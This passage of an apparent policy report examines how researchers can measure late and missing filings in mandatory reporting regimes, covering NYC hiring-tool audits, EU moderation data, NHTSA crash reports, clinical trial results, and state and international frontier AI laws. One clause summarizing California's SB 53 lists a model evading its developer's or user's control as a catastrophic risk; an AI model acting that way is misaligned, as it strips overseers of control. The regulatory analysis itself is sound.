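The tools in the posted audits probably score better than the typical tool. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in those audits were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fines. The researchers found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may have removed the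 audit because it stopped using the tool.

Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116. The city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results. One report disappeared before the team could verify its data, so they had to drop it.

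Many audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose an audit covers 100 men, of whom 50 advance, and 100 women, of whom 45 advance, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants do not state their sex, and 20 of them advance. If those 20 are all men and the other 30 all women, the true rates are 70 of 120 and 45 of 130, for a ratio of 0.59. That is the worst case, but Gerchick's team found that accounting for missing data could often lower the ratio below 0.8 for a tool that had appeared to pass.

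### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. The comptroller's staff had made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer instead, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

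The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data. The 32 came from lists of published audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had put together, and nobody had checked the employers that posted nothing.

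The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The resource constraint is a reasonable explanation, but the lack of evidence isn't reassuring when most of the test complaints were misrouted. *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller concluded that it could and rarely did. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

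Enforcement may become more active because the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Other states aren't necessarily copying the audits. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires written notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026), so researchers there will have much less to collect.

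### Content moderation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each decision to remove content, restrict its reach or suspend an account. The European Commission has collected these explanations, called statements of reasons, in a public database since September 2023. The largest platforms must also publish regular transparency reports. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), these include the number of user complaints and the error rate of automated moderation.

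*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, 2024) analyzed 131 million statements that platforms submitted to the DSA Transparency Database in November 2023 alone. It found some gains in transparency but also considerable compliance problems, because the database's structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) calls the database an unprecedented resource for comparing how platforms moderate content, though the database contains only what platforms report about themselves.

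Companies describe the same moderation activity in their transparency reports and in the database, so researchers can compare the two without inside access. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) summarizes such comparisons by several teams. X's transparency reports indicated that it used some automation, but X reported no automated actions in the database. Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their reports but listed no fully automated actions in the database. Someone using only the database would conclude that people made the final decisions on all three platforms.

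The mismatch means that at least one account is wrong or that the two use different definitions, but it doesn't show which. If software removes an image because it matches one that a moderator has already judged illegal, one employee could reasonably record the removal as fully automated and another as partly human. The Commission may also be partly at fault, since researchers have found that the database doesn't suit the platforms' reporting needs. But many platforms don't explain how they compile the figures in their transparency reports, so outsiders can't work out what caused the difference.

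The same caution applies to reported speed. A platform that entered a post's removal date as its publication date would appear to have removed it instantly. Everhart's team faced the same problem with the dates in manufacturers' adverse event reports.

*From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of the consistency of Instagram's compliance data, notes that the Commission has since issued official templates for transparency reports. The templates should make platforms easier to compare. They will resolve the contradictions between the reports and the database only if both use the same definition of automation and platforms apply it in the same way.

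Even perfect entries would not include the total amount of content that breaks the rules, so a high number of removals can't show whether a platform has more illegal content or is better at finding it.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, is meant to do all the driving within set conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash met a severity threshold,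 which is lower for automated driving systems.

NHTSA names the companies that have to report, so unlike New York's employers, they can't decide that the order doesn't apply to them. But they may not know about every crash. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and a manufacturer whose cars send back little data may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may therefore report more crashes.

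The agency publishes the reports as the companies submit them, except for personal information and material the companies claim is confidential. Companies can claim confidentiality for three of the public fields: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Those are the fields an outsider most needs to work out why a crash happened.

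For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every crash narrative, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles. In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 narratives. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, though a few were concerning. The redactions had hidden a record that was mostly favorable to Tesla, which is a good reason not to treat secrecy as proof of guilt. But redaction remains a problem for driver assistance. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, for reasons that Tesla redacted.

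### What researchers can do without mileage

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the reports are valuable for spotting incidents but can't support safety comparisons on their own, because they lack a denominator. Researchers can calculate crash rates only for the few companies that publish their mileage. Waymo is one, and a 2026 analysis found that its driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

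*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) includes every operator by comparing the mix of crash types instead. A language model sorted the narratives into the categories that NHTSA uses for crashes between human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23 to 46 percent as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. The comparison doesn't measure how often the vehicles crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

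Jang also had to clean the data, because a simple count of the filings would have been misleading. The files contained 3,773 filings. Keeping only the latest version of each report left 3,336. Removing crashes in parking lots and those in which the automated system was not confirmed to have been engaged left 3,031. Merging reports of the same crash left 2,668 incidents. About 800 of the original filings were older versions or duplicates.

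Companies also fill in the same field differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator, while Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, listed a remote operator. A search of the 2021–2024 crashes for "None" finds 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

The narratives are even less reliable. In at least 18 of 241 crashes with an injury, the narrative didn't mention the injury, and in at least 237 of 512 crashes where the company had named a police agency, it didn't mention the police. According to the structured fields, the automated vehicle hit the other party in 26 crashes. The language model identified only 7 of these from the narratives, even though Jang had instructed it to consider only where the vehicles made contact. Jang attributes this to how operators frame the events.

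### The 2025 changes to crash reporting

NHTSA's amendments to the order took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes, up from one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They report less severe crashes monthly. For automated driving systems, they no longer have to report minor crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025). When several companies are involved in a crash, usually only one has to report it.

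NHTSA said the old rules imposed unnecessary burdens. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, who argued that companies could develop faster with less "unnecessary process while still advancing safety". Some of the changes probably improve the data. Fewer duplicates mean less cleaning, and a company with five days to investigate can submit a more complete first report. But the new threshold means that counts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not show that crashes had become rarer.

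A small change to the filing schedule may hurt researchers the most. Companies used to file a report every month even if they had nothing new, and now they file only when a reportable crash has occurred. A missing monthly report used to be a visible violation, but now it could mean either that the company had no reportable crashes or that it failed to report them, a problem similar to the one the Cornell students had with employers' websites.

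The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA announced plans to make it permanent through a formal rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. Jang's data include crashes from August 2026, so companies were still filing after April.

### Why the same gaps recur

New York's system is the hardest to study because the duty to file depends on facts that only the employer knows. The city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to file a short statement each year, including those that believe the law doesn't apply to them. An employer that uses hiring software but claims to be out of scope would have to explain why, and the city could check the explanation. This would mean some paperwork for employers, but much less than an audit. Coverage is also an issue for frontier AI developers, who write their own filings too.

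When companies do file, the most reliable fields are the ones that leave them little to interpret. NHTSA itself assigns the identifier that links reports of the same crash. Jang used it to merge reports and then found only five matching pairs it had missed. Whether an airbag deployed is similarly hard to dispute. But whether software "substantially assists" a hiring decision or a moderation decision was automated depends on how the company describes its own work.

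Some of the missing totals would be easier to get than others. Robotaxi operators know how far their fleets drive, so NHTSA could easily ask for the mileage. But nobody knows how many New York employers use tools that the law covers, because each employer decides privately whether its tools are covered.

Regulators' checks have also concentrated on companies that filed something. By October 2025 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting, according to its letter to the company, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). NHTSA had noticed numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier, which it could do because Tesla eventually filed them. If a company never reports a crash, the regulator needs another source, such as police records or insurance claims, to learn that a report is missing.

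## How outsiders can measure late, missing and unreported filings

Inspectors can ask a company for records it failed to file, but outsiders have only public data. If a registry has the right fields, its public data can be enough to measure how many filings are late or missing, as researchers have shown with clinical trials. Counting late filings requires different information from counting missing ones.

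| Question | Calculation | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| How many filings came in on time? | Filings made on time, divided by filings due | Who has to file, the event that starts the clock, the deadline and the filing date |
| How many incidents are in neither of two lists? | One list's total times the other's, divided by the overlap | Enough detail to recognize the same incident in both lists |
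| How many incidents could there be if there are no reports? | About 3, divided by the chance that somebody reports an incident | An estimate of that chance from outside the registry |
| Did a rule or penalty change what companies file? | The same rate before and after | Dated copies of the registry |

### Counting overdue clinical trials

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials, such as drug companies and universities, to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors have one year from the trial's primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day the results are late. For a decade people disagreed about which trials the law covered. The Final Rule, a regulation that took effect in January 2017, settled most of these disagreements by tying coverage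 to specific fields in the registry.

Researchers at the University of Oxford then wrote software to apply the rule to every record. Their website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, lists overdue trials by sponsor, along with the fines the FDA could have imposed. According to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, the software adds a year to the completion date and then allows another 30 days in case the registry is slow to post the results. If the sponsor has a certificate allowing a delay, the software assumes the maximum extension of two years.

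For a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, analyzed all 316,342 trials in the registry on September 16, 2019. They removed 294,817 that the rule did not cover, 16,650 that were not yet due and 666 with a certificate of delay. That left 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had filed on time for 1,722 of them, late for 964 and not at all for 1,523. The compliance rate is therefore:

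compliance rate = filings made on time / filings due = 1,722 / 4,209 = 40.9%

When a record was unclear, the team interpreted it in the sponsor's favor. They left out trials when they could not establish that the law covered them, and if a completion date lacked a day, they assumed the last day of the month. The law holds sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their own entries, so a sponsor whose trial looks overdue only because it entered the wrong date is still in breach.

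Later studies repeated the count using the same approach. DeVito and Goldacre did so in January 2021 (*Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*), and Long and Fox did so in October 2022 (*Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007*, a conference poster from the consultancy Envision Pharma Group).

| Date of the data | Trials due | Filed on time | Filed at any time | Source |
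|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% | DeVito and colleagues |
| January 2021 | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% | DeVito and Goldacre |
| October 2022 | 13,914 | 41.5% | 73.5% | Long and Fox |

In 2022, 5,774 trials complied, which is 41.5 percent of the trials with results due. The poster gives 56.5 percent because it divides by only the trials that have results.

The share filed on time barely changed over three years. The share filed at any time rose, partly because sponsors of older trials had longer to file late. The FDA announced the latest official figure in 2026, and it includes only missing results. Of the trials "highly likely" to be covered, 29.6 percent had none. That is higher than the 26.5 percent missing in the 2022 data, but reporting didn't necessarily get worse, because the FDA used its own method to decide which trials were covered.

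Outsiders can also use the data to see which sponsors file late. In January 2021, sponsors with at most 11 registered trials had filed on time for 19.4 percent of the trials where a filing was due, compared with 66.5 percent for sponsors with 988 or more. This suggests that many late filings come from small organizations without staff for the task, not just from companies hiding bad results. But inexperience is not the whole explanation, because the US government had the lowest on-time rate of any type of sponsor in 2019, at 31.4 percent.

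### Whether publicity or enforcement changed behavior

Publicity alone seems to have done little to improve compliance. The Oxford team put its tracker online in early 2018, and the monthly compliance rate stopped improving that July. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a nonprofit, later used the tracker's data to contact 39 sponsors with poor records. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026, though some sponsors did not improve and others got worse. UAEM gives no figures for similar sponsors that it didn't contact, so some of this small gain might have happened without the outreach.

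Most sponsors that receive a warning letter from the FDA about missing results file them soon afterward. The agency starts with a pre-notice, a warning that it will check the record again after 30 days. If the results are still missing, it can issue a public notice of noncompliance and then a fine. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used a freedom of information request to obtain every pre-notice the FDA had sent from 2013 to April 2021. Of the 57 sponsors that received one about missing results, more than 90 percent had filed by August 2021, typically within about three weeks of the letter. The FDA chose whom to warn and there was no comparison group, but the letters probably prompted the filings, since so many overdue sponsors filed so soon after receiving one.

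The effect on everyone else is much less clear. Long and Fox compared compliance before and after April 2021, when the FDA issued its first notice of noncompliance, and found that it rose from 40.7 to 42.3 percent. With thousands of trials, this small rise is statistically significant, but that does not show that the notice caused it. Two other comparisons on their poster, apparently around later notices, show a rise of half a percentage point and a fall of one point. The poster's yearly rates never exceed 40.9 percent, which is hard to reconcile with 42.3 percent for the whole period after April 2021.

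With so few penalties, a weak general effect is to be expected. Thousands of trials were overdue when the FDA had sent 57 letters. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on noncompliance listed eight notices and no fines. The agency sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). It has also tried to reach more sponsors at once, sending reminders on March 30, 2026 to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials.

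If that campaign works, the tracker should show it. The agency could have learned more by sending the reminders in random order over several months, because sponsors not yet contacted would have been a fair comparison group for those already contacted.

### When nobody knows what was due

To calculate a compliance rate, outsiders need the due set, the complete list of filings that the law requires. They have this list for clinical trials because sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, long before anybody knows the result. A missing result therefore appears as an empty field in an existing record.

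Most of the registries covered so far have no equivalent. For example, Everhart's team calculated that 71 percent of adverse event reports were on time, but that is a share of only the reports the FDA received. Suppose a company learns of 100 reportable events, files 45 reports on time and 5 late, and never files the other 50. Its record will show 90 percent on time, while its true compliance rate is 45 percent. A company could improve its apparent record by never filing a report once it has missed the deadline.

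New York's hiring law has the same problem. The Cornell students found audits from 14 of the 267 employers with local job openings, so the compliance rate could be anywhere from about 5 percent, if the law covered all 267, to 100 percent, if it covered only those 14.

Choosing the wrong due set can change the answer just as much. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials whose results were missing more than 395 days after completion. According to the tracker, only 4 of them were breaking US law, which doesn't cover most trials run by British universities. Both numbers are useful, but the first measures a gap in medical knowledge and the second measures lawbreaking. The 4 is probably too low, because a federal court ruled in February 2020 that the law also applies to trials from 2007 to 2017, which the tracker had left out.

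The operators of ClinicalTrials.gov know which trials the law covers but don't publish this, so the Oxford team had to infer it from other fields. For some older trials the deciding field is confidential, because it would reveal whether a company had applied to the FDA about a product. A public yes-or-no field for "results required" would have saved the researchers most of this work without disclosing why.

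Even a good due set covers only what sponsors register. DeVito and Goldacre found that sponsors had registered 88.4 percent of covered trials on time, but that figure excludes trials that nobody ever registered. Rates for later steps can also mislead by leaving trials out. The same study found that 99.1 percent of trials with full results also had the required documents, such as the study protocol, but this rate excludes the 3,414 of 8,863 due trials that had no full results. Only 107 of those had any documents.

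Researchers also have to decide what counts as a filing. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a study of trials in the European Union, where sponsors must post a scientific summary and one for lay readers. Some sponsors had uploaded scientific summaries without participant numbers or main results, and others had redacted the data. A program that checked only whether a file existed would have counted these summaries as compliant. Under the study's stricter standard, fewer than half of the trials complied on time. Pkhakadze's *Key Finding* (2026) puts on-time posting at 48 percent and describes new enforcement measures by the European Medicines Agency.

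### Estimating the incidents in neither list

Nobody registers an AI incident in advance, so there is no list of reports that are due. But if two lists cover the same kind of incident, their overlap can help estimate how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

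Suppose one tracker lists 40 incidents, another lists 30, and 12 appear in both. The first tracker caught 12 of the second tracker's 30, or 40 percent. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 40 entries are 40 percent of the total, so the total is about 100. In general:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the lists, m is the number of incidents in both, and N is the estimated total. Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are in neither. The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12, and a standard 95 percent interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

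Researchers have to match incidents correctly across the two trackers. If they fail to recognize 3 of the 12 shared incidents because the trackers describe them differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. Researchers therefore need dates, locations and product names even if they only want a count. If the trackers define an incident differently, researchers must first remove entries that only one of them would accept.

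The formula's most serious problem is its assumption that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the other list. Trackers built from news reports probably violate this assumption, because a famous case is likely to appear in all of them and an obscure one may appear in none.

Suppose there are 200 incidents, of which 50 are famous and 150 obscure. Each tracker catches 80 percent of the famous ones and 20 percent of the obscure ones, so each lists 40 + 30 = 70 incidents. On average they will share 32 famous and 6 obscure incidents, or 38 in all. The formula gives 70 × 70 / 38, or about 129 instead of 200, because the large overlap among famous cases makes both trackers look more thorough than they are.

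Researchers can solve this by applying the formula to each group separately, if they can tell the two apart. The famous cases give 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 and the obscure ones 30 × 30 / 6 = 150, which add up to the correct 200. No tracker records fame, but severity, country and type of harm might be reasonable substitutes. Some differences would remain within each group, so for two trackers that rely on the press, the result is better treated as a minimum.

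A better second list would come from a different source, such as court records or insurance claims. But if the lists are too different, with one covering only Europe and the other mostly the United States, they will share few incidents and the formula will overestimate the total.

### How little zero reports prove

Some products have no reports at all, so there is no overlap to study. Researchers can still calculate the largest number of incidents reasonably compatible with an empty record. If people report each incident independently with probability *p*, the chance that *N* incidents produce no reports is (1 − p)ᴺ. When *p* is small, the largest *N* that keeps this chance at 5 percent or more is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

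If *p*, the chance that an incident leads to a report, is 5 percent, an empty record is compatible with up to about 3/0.05 = 60 incidents (the exact limit is 58). If *p* is 1 percent, the limit is about 300, and even if *p* is 50 percent, it is 4. These are upper limits, so a product with no reports may well have had no incidents. But an empty record means little unless people report most incidents or the limit is small compared with how much people use the product. For example, 60 incidents would be much more alarming in a thousand uses than in ten million.

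Assuming independence makes the calculation too optimistic. If a company has a policy of not reporting, or doesn't know that it has to, all of its incidents go unreported. If there is a 10 percent chance that a company never files anything, an empty record has at least a 10 percent probability however many incidents there were, so it can't set an upper limit on the number of incidents at the 95 percent confidence level.

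### Following a registry over time

Repeated copies of a registry, called snapshots, show what companies changed, while a single copy shows only the current entries. If a sponsor moves its completion date from January to September and then files the following August, a researcher who has only the final record will count the filing as on time, but one who saved the earlier version can see that it came seven months after the original deadline. DeVito and colleagues downloaded the entire registry at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019. The tracker also has a separate category for sponsors that submit results and then withdraw them before the registry finishes its quality check.

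The rates in the earlier table are cumulative, so thousands of old trials dilute any improvement among new ones. Subtracting one snapshot's counts from the next shows how the newly added trials did. Between September 2019 and January 2021, 4,654 trials joined the due set, and sponsors filed on time for 1,777 of them (38 percent). Between January 2021 and the 2022 count, 5,051 joined, and sponsors filed on time for 2,275 (45 percent). That seven-point rise is larger than any change in the cumulative rates. It coincides with the first notices of noncompliance, but also with the recovery from the early pandemic. Sponsors can also revise old records between counts, so the rise is only weak evidence that enforcement helped.

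Comparing filings before and after a new rule has similar problems. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and August 2012 and found that sponsors had reported 13.4 percent within a year. The 2019 figure, after the Final Rule, was 40.9 percent, but part of that threefold increase may come from identifying more accurately which trials were due to report. The earlier researchers had to guess which trials the law covered, and DeVito and colleagues argue that they included some it did not. Tidmarsh coauthored a 2025 study comparing reporting before and after the rule, and describes it in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*. It found improvement, especially in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, but many sponsors still did not comply.

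The measured reporting rate also depends on which trials are counted. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked only at trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the 2007 law's requirements and for all 41 that came under them. But these sponsors had just won approval for a drug and were dealing closely with the FDA. Among all trials covered by the law, the compliance rate was only about 40 percent.

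A stronger design adds a comparison group that the rule doesn't affect. If the on-time filing rate rises by 10 percentage points for trials that a new rule covers and by 8 points for similar trials that it doesn't, the rule probably accounts for only about 2 of the 10 points.

### Random inspection

Snapshots and comparisons don't show *p*, the chance that somebody reports an incident. The best way to estimate it is to choose companies or hospitals at random, search their internal records for reportable incidents, and check how many reached the registry.

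If inspectors visited 20 randomly chosen hospitals and found 200 reportable incidents, 10 of them in the registry, the estimate of *p*, the share of incidents that reach the registry, would be about 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 2.4 to 9 percent. The true interval would be wider, because incidents at the same hospital tend to have similar chances of being in the registry. An empty record at another hospital would then be compatible with up to about 33 incidents if *p* is 9 percent, and up to about 125 if *p* is 2.4 percent.

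Inspections have to be chosen at random because other ways of choosing them pick out unusual cases. The FDA finds missing trial results through its research inspections and through complaints, so its cases don't show how common violations are. New York's comptroller rechecked only employers that had posted an audit, so the violation rate among those that hadn't could be higher or lower.

Outsiders can't demand internal records, but they can sometimes test one stage of the process. The New York comptroller did this by making test complaints through a hotline, and three quarters of them were misdirected. For complaints made through that hotline, *p* could not have been much above 25 percent, even if every affected applicant had called.

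Even a full inspection misses incidents that nobody noticed. If a hospital's staff recognize half of an AI tool's serious errors and the hospital reports 10 percent of those, an inspector who reads the hospital's incident log will estimate *p* at 10 percent, when the true figure is 5 percent. To find the errors that staff missed, the inspector has to take a random sample of the tool's past cases, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong, and have specialists review them again.

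## What frontier AI developers must file today and who can read it

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have filing duties too. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's start in January 2027. The European Union and China have their own systems. Under these laws, outsiders can read much of what developers write about their products but almost nothing of what they report when something goes wrong.

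### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates.

Outsiders can often find a company's revenue, but they can't measure how much computing it used. A developer near the threshold therefore decides for itself whether the law applies, much as New York City's employers do with hiring software. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

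Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers decide what to promise in their frameworks, but they must then keep those promises. They must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

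Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can put all of this in its system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release.

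The state keeps no central collection of these documents. Developers post them on their own websites, so a researcher has to gather them company by company. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to keep old versions online, and Gerchick's team lost some of New York City's bias audits because they didn't stay online. Developers may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

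Two other filings go to the California Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential. Large developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

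The incident form has to cover only four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to name the model, so an official might struggle to match an incident to the right transparency report. It also doesn't have to give the date of discovery, although the 15-day reporting deadline runs from that date. Unless the developer volunteers it, the office can't tell from the form whether the report is late.

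SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. Instead, starting January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the first report lists no incidents, that will be weak evidence that none happened. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees this area, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

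### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it closely into line with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same template. The amended New York law and the Illinois law both take effect on January 1, 2027, and give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

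Illinois has added the most to the template. The table shows what a large developer must file there and in California.

| Filing | California | Illinois | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2028 | The document, with redactions |
| Transparency report | At or before each release | At or before each release | The report, with redactions |
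| Independent audit | Not required | Yearly from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report |
| Risk from internal use | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Nothing |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Anonymized summaries, from 2027 in California and 2029 in Illinois |
| Ownership statement | Not required | Yearly from 2027 | A list of developers that filed |

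The audits will probably matter most to outsiders. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see unredacted documents, and their reports must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. Developers then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would save researchers some of the hand-coding that the FDA's summaries require.

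Illinois's list of developers is the closest thing to a registry in any of the three laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the ownership statement must give the developer's business names, Illinois addresses, owners and contacts, and that the state emergency management agency will publish the names of the companies that file one. Operating without a statement can cost a developer $1,000 a day. But a company that fails to file when required will be missing from the list, like the New York City employers that posted no audit.

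*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for requiring frameworks and system cards, which anyone can read and criticize, but a weaker one for incident reports, since only a few officials will learn from them.

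LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange their confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help regulators spot an incident that a developer reported in one state and not another, but it wouldn't give the public more access.

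The yearly summaries may also become less complete. All three states let developers meet some of their duties by following an equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes. California can accept a federal standard that doesn't require developers to send incident reports to the state. If it approved such a standard and most developers switched to it, the state's summary could show fewer incidents even if more occurred.

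### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of danger than any US state law.

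Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework, and a report on each model before they release it in the EU. They also report serious incidents, with deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A cyberattack that hurts nobody can therefore be reportable in Europe even if the damage is modest, whereas in California it would generally have to cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

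The European public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and incident reports are confidential. But the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Researchers could learn from that list which models should have a framework and a report, even if they couldn't read either.

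The EU's better-known public database covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Companies must register each system before selling it. An entry for a hiring tool would include little about the general-purpose model underneath, and a frontier model that its developer sells as a chatbot may not need an entry. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

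China's list is closer to the FDA's. Companies must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The regulator publishes a list of the services that have completed the process, with each one's name, company, location, filing number and date. At the end of March 2025, the list had 346 services, plus 159 applications that ran on a model another company had already filed.

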